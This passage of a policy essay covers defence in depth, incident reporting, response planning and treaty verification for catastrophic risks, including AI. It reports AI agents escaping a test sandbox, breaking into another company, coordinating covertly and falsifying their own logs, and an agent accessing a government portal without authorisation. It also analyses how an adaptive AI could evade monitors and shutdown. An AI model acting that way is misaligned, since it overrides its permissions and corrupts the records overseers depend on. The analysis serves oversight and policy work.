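Finally, a company can reach a threshold without having decided what to do next. OpenAI had committed to halting further development at its Critical level, but Stelling and colleagues found that it hadn't said how much security would be sufficient. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It had paused some internal work on Astra in August until stricter controls were in place, so it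 did take the danger seriously. But nobody could have worked out in advance from the framework how long a halt Critical would require, or whether it would require one at all.

Reactor licences are much more specific. If an emergency generator fails, the operator must typically repair it within a fixed time, 72 hours at many plants, or begin shutting the reactor down. The regulator and the operator agree on that deadline before anything breaks, when neither is losing money by waiting.

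## Building layers: prevention, response and resilience

A capability threshold determines when stronger safeguards are needed, but not which ones. No single safeguard is reliable enough for a danger on this scale. Engineers usually address this problem with defence in depth, using several protective layers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In a nuclear reactor, for example, metal cladding encloses the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core, and a concrete building encloses the vessel.

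### The three-layer model

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this idea to humanity as a whole. A catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone, and people can intervene at each stage. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from growing, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is therefore a product:

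p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that someone releases an engineered virus, a 20% chance that the release becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that humanity then dies out. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% chance of extinction, or 1 in 5,000.

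Halving any one of the three probabilities halves the result, so planners should ask which they can halve most often with the money they have. In the example, cutting c from 10% to 9% lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth. Cutting e from 1% to 0.5% is a smaller change in percentage points but halves the risk.

A large asteroid impact would be a global catastrophe almost at once, so a response would have little chance of working. A probability of failure close to 100% is usually hard to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and none on response.

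By design, the model excludes existential catastrophes that people survive, which is a serious gap when it is applied to AI. One way to fill the gap is to let e stand for the chance that people never regain control over AI systems. This changes which measures count as resilience, because a well-stocked bunker keeps people alive but does little to restore that control.

### Splitting a budget between the layers

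The argument for funding all three layers depends on diminishing returns. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, and spending $x billion on a layer divides its failure rate by 1 + x. Someone with $6 billion could compare these options.

| Spending | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| $6 billion on prevention | 1.4% | 10% | 10% | 0.014% |
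| $2 billion on each layer | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0037% |

Splitting the money is almost four times as effective because the first billion spent on a layer halves its failure rate, while the sixth reduces it by only a seventh. If every billion halved a layer's failure rate, the split would make no difference, since six halvings reduce the product of the failure rates by the same amount however they are divided among the layers.

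A small budget may be best spent on a single layer. If early spending on prevention were four times as effective as spending on the other layers, dividing the failure rate by 1 + 4x (with x in billions of dollars), the first $750 million should all go to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend defence in depth only for those who can spend a fairly large total.

They also leave out how one layer can interfere with another. Their example is a pandemic in which travel restrictions slow a disease's spread but also delay research on a treatment. In AI, a monitoring system needs wide access to be useful, and that access gives an attacker another way in.

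Prevention also reduces disasters short of extinction, which the extinction figure does not count. Halving c halves the number of catastrophes of every size, while halving e only makes global catastrophes less likely to cause extinction. A government that cares about these smaller disasters should therefore favour prevention when the costs are equal.

### The layers for each risk

| Risk | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
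|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Arms control, reliable warning systems, crisis communication | Talks to stop a war from escalating | Food stocks and substitute foods |
| Pandemic | Laboratory safety, checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Surveillance, isolation, vaccines and drugs | Protective equipment for essential workers, isolated communities |
| Climate change | Emission cuts | Adaptation, such as sea walls and heat-tolerant crops | Food reserves, help for people who have to move |
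| Autonomous AI | Alignment, testing, secure storage of models | Detection and shutdown | Institutions and services that can work without AI |

Response is the weakest layer of defence against nuclear war. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 because slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to resolve. Such a line can prevent a war that neither side wants, and it might stop a limited one from spreading, but nobody can recall a missile in flight.

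Resilience to nuclear war depends largely on food, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30% of annual consumption. If harvests fell by half, the stocks would cover the shortfall for about seven months. Livestock eat about a third of all cereals, and if people ate that grain instead, the stocks would last nearly two years. These estimates assume that countries keep sharing and transporting food, which a war would make much harder.

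Speed matters most in a pandemic. If cases double every four days, a response that begins 12 days earlier faces an eighth as many cases. Surveillance allows an earlier response, but countermeasures must also arrive quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and governments and drug companies have since adopted a target of 100 days. Preventing deliberate attacks is the weakest layer, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and a weapons laboratory can look like any other.

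Climate change fits the model less well because it doesn't start at a particular moment. Emission cuts reduce both the chance of a catastrophe and its eventual size. Adaptation can still save many lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. After the country built shelters and a warning system, Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 people there in 2007. But adaptation becomes more expensive and less effective as warming continues, so it can't make up indefinitely for a failure to cut emissions.

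Work on autonomous AI risk focuses mostly on prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds plenty of work on alignment, testing, usage limits and audits, some on monitoring, and very little on how organisations would manage a crisis together. China's emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025, set out four phases: preparation, early warning, emergency response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that the core of a frontier safety framework corresponds to the first two, so it covers little of what would need to happen after a serious failure.

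California's Senate Bill 1047 would have strengthened the response layer by requiring developers to maintain a way to shut their models down and to undergo annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither requirement, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Shutdown and resilience also depend on each other. If hospitals, banks and power companies could no longer work without a certain AI system, officials might hesitate for days before switching it off, even with strong evidence that it was dangerous. Backups that let those services run for a week on older software and human staff would make shutdown a costly nuisance instead, so money spent on them also strengthens the response layer.

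### When layers fail together

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, a threat gets through all of them 0.1% of the time. But suppose that whatever passes the first layer has an 80% chance of passing each of the others. The result is then:

10% × 80% × 80% = 6.4%

This is 64 times higher, although the first layer is no worse than before. The formula p = c × g × e remains correct, because g and e are probabilities given that the earlier layers have failed. The mistake is to assume that a layer stops threats that have already beaten another layer as well as it stops ordinary threats.

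This kind of correlation doesn't require deception. Suppose one AI system in ten is capable enough to get past any given layer 90% of the time, while the others succeed only 1% of the time. Each layer, tested separately, lets through about 10% of systems. All three together let through about 7%, because nearly every system that passes the first layer is one of the capable ones.

More layers of the same type would help very little. A fourth layer that also missed 80% of the threats that passed the others would only reduce the 6.4% to 5.1%. Replacing one of the three with a layer that failed independently 10% of the time would reduce it to 0.8%. A company that already has two AI monitors built from the same model should therefore prefer a physical power switch to a third monitor.

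A company can check for correlated failures by testing later layers on the attempts that got past earlier ones. If 100 of 1,000 simulated attacks evade the first layer, about ten of those should evade the second if the layers are independent. If 80 do, the failures are correlated, as in the example. Testing the second layer on a fresh set of 1,000 attacks would not reveal this correlation.

### Whether an adaptive AI defeats several layers at once

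Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a hostile AI as an "agency risk", a deliberate actor that can foresee people's plans for survival and respond to them. Failing to detect an asteroid does not make stored food less useful after the impact. However, an AI system clever enough to recognise a safety test might also be good at hiding from monitors and anticipating attempts to shut it down, so the same ability could defeat all three layers.

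An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that layers can fail together. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, that about 700 joined the attack, and that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. The same systems therefore escaped containment and damaged the records that monitors would rely on.

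But Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. The agents' success against OpenAI's defences did not fully carry over to another organisation's. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were looking for answers to their test. Agents trying above all to avoid attention might have been harder to catch.

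We can't tell from one incident whether the true figure is nearer 10% or 80%. But the incident does suggest that independence has to come from real differences between the layers, such as different owners, different software and people who don't rely on the AI system's own account of what it did. Independence is least safe to assume when a single developer builds, tests and monitors the layers with its own models.

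Layers can also fail together for the older risks. A terrorist can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop. If diplomacy fails and nuclear war follows, the war also destroys the ports and railways needed to deliver food. But with natural pandemics and climate change, no adversary is searching for weaknesses in the defences, so planners have more reason to expect that a layer that worked last time will work again.

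### The case for putting resilience first

Some people would invest mainly in resilience, whatever the risk, because prevention requires someone to identify the danger in advance, while a food reserve is useful even if nobody foresaw what ruined the harvest. Prevention also has to succeed repeatedly. If safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each serious incident, the chance that at least one of 100 independent incidents gets through is about 63%.

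*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear how plausibly nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could cause extinction. But it argues that avoiding these catastrophes or handling them well would also help a civilisation prepare for less familiar threats that could cause extinction, because it would have more resources, better coordination and more foresight.

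The geographical evidence partly supports this position. *No Place to Hide?* compares regions' resilience to seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. Isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralisation help against several of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation, and no place is resilient to everything. The helpful features can also conflict, since a remote island may escape a pandemic but then run out of spare parts.

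The value of additional shelters is uncertain, even for preventing extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an argument that they would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already give humanity some protection. Sheltering people from a hostile AI would be harder still, since it could plan around any shelter it knew about.

Resilience seems to be the best use of extra money once a nuclear war can no longer be stopped, because food is then the main thing planners can still affect. Resilience is a poor substitute for prevention where a catastrophe would leave people alive but permanently powerless. For AI, Mengesha holds that prevention still matters most for existential risk, but that additional effort may do more good elsewhere because so little has gone into preparing for failure.

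### How quickly each field must report an incident

A response can't start until the right people know that something has happened. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted a convention on early notification. Countries that follow the International Health Regulations now have a similar duty to report outbreaks. AI developers have several different rules, which Zhang and colleagues compare.

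| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | 24 hours after the national assessment, which must itself take no more than 48 hours |
| 1986 nuclear convention | An accident at a reactor or similar facility that could release significant radiation across a border | "Forthwith", with no number of hours |
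| European Code of Practice for AI | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| European Code of Practice for AI | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An AI safety incident | 72 hours |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or injury |

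The nuclear and health rules require governments to inform other governments, directly or through an international body. California's law requires a company to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a company could comply fully without telling victims in other countries.

Under the European Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should encourage early reports, since a company that fears liability has a reason to wait for its lawyers. The older regimes also lack a strong penalty for failing to report. Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the health regulations has lagged behind their formal commitments.

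California's definition of an incident matters more than its deadline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. Mission Local adds a fourth, dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, which counts only if it happens outside an evaluation. An AI system that escaped and copied itself but injured nobody could therefore fall outside the definition.

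State officials defend a narrow reporting rule by arguing that the law should not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. An office that received thousands of trivial reports might well miss a serious one. But most lessons about existential risk come from near misses, and a rule that covers only incidents causing death or injury excludes most near misses.

California has other sources of information. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). CalMatters (2025) describes protections for employees who assess critical safety incidents and want to warn the public. Neither the summaries nor the protections give the state a reliable warning within days.

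### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's technical account dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. People outside the responsible organisation noticed first, as with Chernobyl.

Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity earlier, in May. The company let outside investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its own investigation had worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the May activity was a clear warning that managers ignored or a faint one that made sense only afterwards.

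At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under Senate Bill 53. According to KQED, the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, and nobody had died or been injured. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts soon afterwards, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

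In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. Australia's government learned of it much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from documents a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
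| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident during a review of past agent activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the national signals agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

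OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the agency rated the incident low-impact. The delays would have mattered far more if the agent had still been active.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If California's 15-day rule had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email. A 24-hour rule would have made it due on 13 August. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the incident, so Australia needed OpenAI to detect it sooner as well as report it sooner.

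It also needed a better way to receive one. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. and waited nearly 36 hours for the agency's daily check of the inbox, which also received ordinary cybersecurity tips from the public. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had created for such problems, heard about the email nine days after it arrived, when an adviser to the minister asked whether anyone had involved the institute.

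OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He promised immediate notification in future and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Partial reports will sometimes be wrong, but the recipient can correct a false alarm more easily than it can recover two lost months.

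OpenAI has also asked Congress for clear incident-reporting rules and greater national preparedness. According to The Next Web, it proposed in California that developers be required to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would probably count, but the Medicare case is less certain because it depends on whether non-public statistics about medical spending are "confidential information". A simpler rule would cover any unauthorised access by an AI agent to someone else's system and leave severity to be assessed later.

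### The coordination gap and a registry of plans

Mengesha argues that developers' frameworks specify what will trigger action inside each company but give little detail on how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together. He gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. The incident might be harmless or the start of something much worse, and the organisations involved could be discussing that question together for the first time.

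He attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits if society can absorb a shock, but the company that pays for standby staff or agrees to slow down bears the cost. Companies also prefer vague plans because they leave more freedom in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players facing a shared danger threshold no longer contributed enough to avoid it when they didn't know where it was.

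His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. For each scenario, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the organisations concerned would see the detailed responses.

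In the scenario of the self-copying model, suppose the developer plans to ask the cloud provider to suspend the accounts the model is using. The provider plans to suspend paying customers only if the police request it, and the police plan to wait until the provider confirms a crime. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but together they would leave the model running, and an official who read all three could see this in an afternoon.

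Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. The bond could backfire, because companies could protect their money by declaring few triggers or wording them loosely. The registry would work better if the authority set some triggers itself.

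He acknowledges that it could also fail because the scenarios are too narrow, because companies file plans that they can't or won't carry out, or because everyone mistakes a filed plan for readiness. He also thinks a worldwide registry is unrealistic while states distrust one another, and would start with national registries or agreements between a few countries that use compatible procedures. A modest version would need only some scenarios, organisations willing to file, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, so it could be tried before anyone has settled how likely the scenarios are.

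### How to exercise a response plan

American nuclear reactor operators have to test their emergency plans every two years in a full exercise with local and state authorities, while federal officials watch and record what goes wrong. An AI response plan needs similar practice, beginning with a tabletop exercise in which the people who would make the decisions talk through a scenario hour by hour.

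The organisers should withhold some information, since a real incident would begin with ambiguous evidence. They might first reveal only that an agent has used an unexpected amount of computing power, then an hour later that a company abroad has reported an intrusion. Participants would have to decide whom to tell and what to switch off before they know whether the events are connected.

Discussion won't reveal every fault, so some tests should use real systems without warning. A developer could send a realistic report, marked inside as an exercise, to a government's incident inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. If nobody with the authority to act knew about it within four hours, the test would have exposed the weakness that delayed Australia's response, at almost no cost. A company could also shut down a model its own staff use every day to find out which services stop working and how long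 the shutdown takes.

The exercise should also remove whatever the incident might disable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. An AI exercise should likewise assume that the system can read the company's messages and alter its logs, and then test whether staff can still reach one another, verify what has happened and cut the power.

Organisers need to set the passing standard before the exercise begins, or participants will be tempted to call any result a success. For the self-copying model, they could require that the cloud provider is notified within one hour, that the accounts are suspended within four, and that staff find at least 19 of 20 planted copies. If staff find only 15, they should fix their search methods and repeat the exercise with the copies in new places.

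## Binding other actors: agreements and verification

Even if a developer tests its safeguards and rehearses its response plan, a competitor abroad that neglects both could cause the catastrophe these precautions are meant to prevent. Governments deal with this through agreements. The form an agreement needs depends largely on whether a single defector could cause the catastrophe and whether the other parties would notice in time to stop it. Verification, or checking compliance by inspection or measurement, helps only with detecting a defection.

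### How many defectors it takes

Suppose ten countries sign an agreement and each independently has a 2% chance per year of secretly breaking it. If the agreement limits carbon emissions and the ten emit equal amounts, one country's cheating loses about a tenth of the planned cuts. If it bans something that could cause a global catastrophe even when only one country has it, a single violation could be enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18% per year.

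| Risk | Could one defector be enough? | Could others see it? | Main reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, with a large arsenal | Usually, because missiles and enrichment plants are hard to hide | Fear of falling behind a rival |
| Natural pandemic | Yes, by concealing an outbreak | Only once travellers carry it abroad | Reporting costs trade and tourism |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Rarely | Military advantage or malice |
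| Climate change | No | Yes, from fuel records and satellites | Others share the benefit of a country's cuts |
| Autonomous AI | Possibly, if one system escapes control | Partly: large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Fear of falling behind, and profit |

In a race, such as the one for nuclear weapons, each side might prefer that both stop, but stopping alone is the worst outcome. Good verification can make an agreement possible because it lets each side check that the other has stopped too.

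Climate change is mainly a free-riding problem. Suppose a country suffers 2% of the world's climate damage. If it spends $10 billion on emissions cuts that prevent $100 billion of damage worldwide, it saves itself only $2 billion, so it has a financial reason not to make them. Other countries can already see when it isn't cutting, so better inspection would change little. They have to make cutting cheaper or refusing more expensive.

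A government may withhold information about an outbreak to protect its trade. Suppose reporting a new disease would cost a country $5 billion in lost trade, while staying silent would carry a 10% chance of a pandemic that would cost the country $20 billion and the world $1 trillion. The government expects to lose $2 billion by staying silent and $5 billion by reporting, so it has a financial reason to stay silent, even though the world's expected loss from its silence is $100 billion. A reward of more than $3 billion for reporting would reverse that incentive.

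AI is mostly a race, with some of the outbreak problem mixed in, since a company that reports a dangerous incident can lose customers.

The detection rate an agreement needs also depends on the penalty. If a party gains G from cheating unnoticed and loses P when caught, it benefits on average from cheating unless the chance of detection exceeds G ÷ (G + P). With a gain of 10, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter cheating if the penalty is 40, and about 67% if the penalty is 5. But this calculation assumes that punishment can come afterwards. Where one violation could be catastrophic, inspectors have to detect it before the violator completes it.

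### Material control: how nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains the method. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, check each building against its declared design, and install cameras and tamper-indicating seals. They choose some items at random, so the operator can't know which ones are safe to falsify.

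The IAEA measures diversion in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone might make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon.

Accounting alone can't always achieve this, so the agency also needs the cameras and seals. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

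No country is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although North Korea left the treaty and then built them. Baker also finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. But inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because the original system concentrated on declared sites. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location and take samples from surfaces.

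Even this stronger system works slowly. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted both kinds of safeguards.

### Computing power as the material to control

The usual AI counterpart to plutonium is the specialised chip, and the counterpart to a significant quantity is the total number of calculations used to train a model (training compute). Suppose an agreement sets that quantity at 10²⁶ operations, the figure above which California's Senate Bill 53 applies. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of its capacity completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a training run of that size would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days. In a country with 3.2 million chips, inspectors could account for 99% of them and still miss enough for one forbidden run.

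The comparison with plutonium becomes less accurate over time. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. If the requirement halved every year, a model that first needed 32,000 chips would need only 4,000 after three years. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

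Finding a chip also reveals little about what it is doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Methods for examining an AI model's internals can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors have no instrument that can detect a dangerous tendency in a model the way a radiation detector can detect nuclear material in a canister.

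### Baker's case that verification is manageable

Baker's conclusion is more optimistic than these difficulties might suggest, but it is also narrower. It covers rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that governments and companies prepare. He then compares the main obstacles with ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

- **Secrecy.** Countries would have to disclose where their data centres are. Nearly all countries already disclose their nuclear energy sites, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they based their weapons.
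- **Cost.** By his rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, provided engineers can develop affordable checks on chips.
- **Lack of precedent.** Every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. Safeguards on research reactors came before safeguards on a country's whole nuclear industry, so an incomplete AI system could be a useful start.

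*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), sets out what inspectors would have to establish. They would need to confirm that declared models come from the training the developer describes, that those models pass the required tests, that all the computing in known data centres is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centres. A careful cheat will target the weakest of these four checks, so a system that catches 90% of violations on three of them and 30% on the fourth has only a 30% chance of catching that cheat.

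The paper proposes six largely independent ways to gather evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and their failures were fully independent, at least one would expose it 88% of the time.

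One technical check is to repeat part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If a developer falsified 5% of its training steps, repeating 100 steps chosen at random would catch at least one false step 99.4% of the time. If it falsified only 0.1%, the same check would catch one about 10% of the time. Sampling often misses small violations, which is one reason the paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months.

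Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. The chip features and monitoring devices will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve a list of problems, and many of these tools have not been built or stress-tested. Baker and colleagues therefore make a good case for funding the research, but a government couldn't sign a treaty today that relied on these tools.

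### Why released weights escape

Even perfect control over training would not stop someone who has a trained model's weights from running it. Training a model might take 32,000 chips, but running a copy could take perhaps eight. A developer can also share the weights and still keep them, whereas a country that gives away uranium has less of it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who advocate governing AI through computing hardware, observe that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

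Hardware verification can still be useful. An agreement could require a developer to pass certain tests before publishing weights, and inspectors could check the tests while the model was still in a known data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features and traffic monitors might even show that a model had stayed contained. But inspectors could not reverse a release or an undetected theft. Hardware verification works best for future models that still need huge data centres, and hardly at all for dangerous models already in circulation.

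### Prohibition without inspection: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation.

Thierer (2023) recounts in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a massive secret weapons programme. South Africa and Iraq also violated the convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention,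 but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention has had some success. No government now claims a right to biological weapons, and a country that wants them has to hide the work from its own scientists as well as from foreigners. A similar treaty for AI might ban systems designed to resist shutdown and could create the same kind of stigma with little effort.

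An agreement on autonomous AI would have less to build on than the Biological Weapons Convention did. The convention bans work based on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A developer could lose control of an AI system while trying to build a useful product, and a ban based on purpose would not cover that. Biological weapons also had few defenders by 1972, whereas autonomous AI agents are a profitable business.

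### Pledge and review: the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own climate target and submits a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Countries report their emissions, experts review the reports, and every five years governments assess their collective progress. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, and any country can leave with a year's notice, as the United States has done twice.

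These weak obligations helped persuade nearly every country to join. UN projections from around the time of the agreement put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. Cheap solar power explains some of that improvement, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the agreement's, since the targets also encouraged investment in solar power.

Frontier safety frameworks already resemble countries' climate pledges, because each company sets its own conditions. But the frameworks have no common unit, so different developers' capability thresholds can't be added up the way countries' tonnes of carbon dioxide can be totalled and compared with a temperature goal. There is also no official review of all the frameworks together.

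The larger problem is that partial compliance achieves less for AI than for climate. If countries representing 80% of emissions keep their climate promises, the world avoids most of the warming that full compliance would have prevented. But if eight of ten AI developers prevent loss of control and the other two are reckless, the catastrophe may still happen in full. Pledge and review could improve ordinary practice among AI companies, but it is a poor defence against the most reckless one.

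### Shared assessment: the IPCC and its AI counterpart

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The panel assesses published research, and government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This procedure is slow and encourages cautious wording, but a government can't easily dismiss a finding that its own delegates accepted. Governments used the panel's first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the UN climate convention two years later. Agreement on the science made these negotiations possible but didn't force countries to cut emissions.

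The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the nearest equivalent. Countries nominate advisers, but independent writers decide its content. The writers can therefore work faster and write more bluntly, but governments are freer to ignore the report.

Speed matters more for AI than for climate. The IPCC takes about seven years to complete each full assessment. If the time AI agents can work alone kept doubling every seven months, it would double 12 times in that period, and almost twice even between annual reports.

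An AI assessment also has less independent evidence to draw on than an IPCC assessment. Any laboratory can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but companies hold much of the best information about the new AI models they sell. An AI panel would therefore need a right to see their internal test results.

### The Baruch Plan and the treaty that came later

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control of nuclear energy to the United Nations. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls it the first formal American proposal for such control. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. It would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

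The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange inspections later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

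Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes like this can win broad support when a technology looks existentially dangerous, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also find that secrecy damaged policymaking and trust.

The next major attempt, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, succeeded partly because it required less. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by the American defence secretary Robert McNamara that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. This prospect alarmed both the Soviet and American governments, which tacitly worked together on the treaty. Four of the eight countries eventually built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its own.

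In a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, RAND's Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and both saw an advantage in stopping others from getting them. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and why restraint would benefit them.

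On this reading, a fairer text alone might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was hardly fair either, since it let five countries keep their weapons, but the two countries best able to enforce it both wanted it. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an excerpt from the Asterisk essay, notes that the treaty also began with serious gaps. It lacked effective verification, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. The Additional Protocol followed almost thirty years later.

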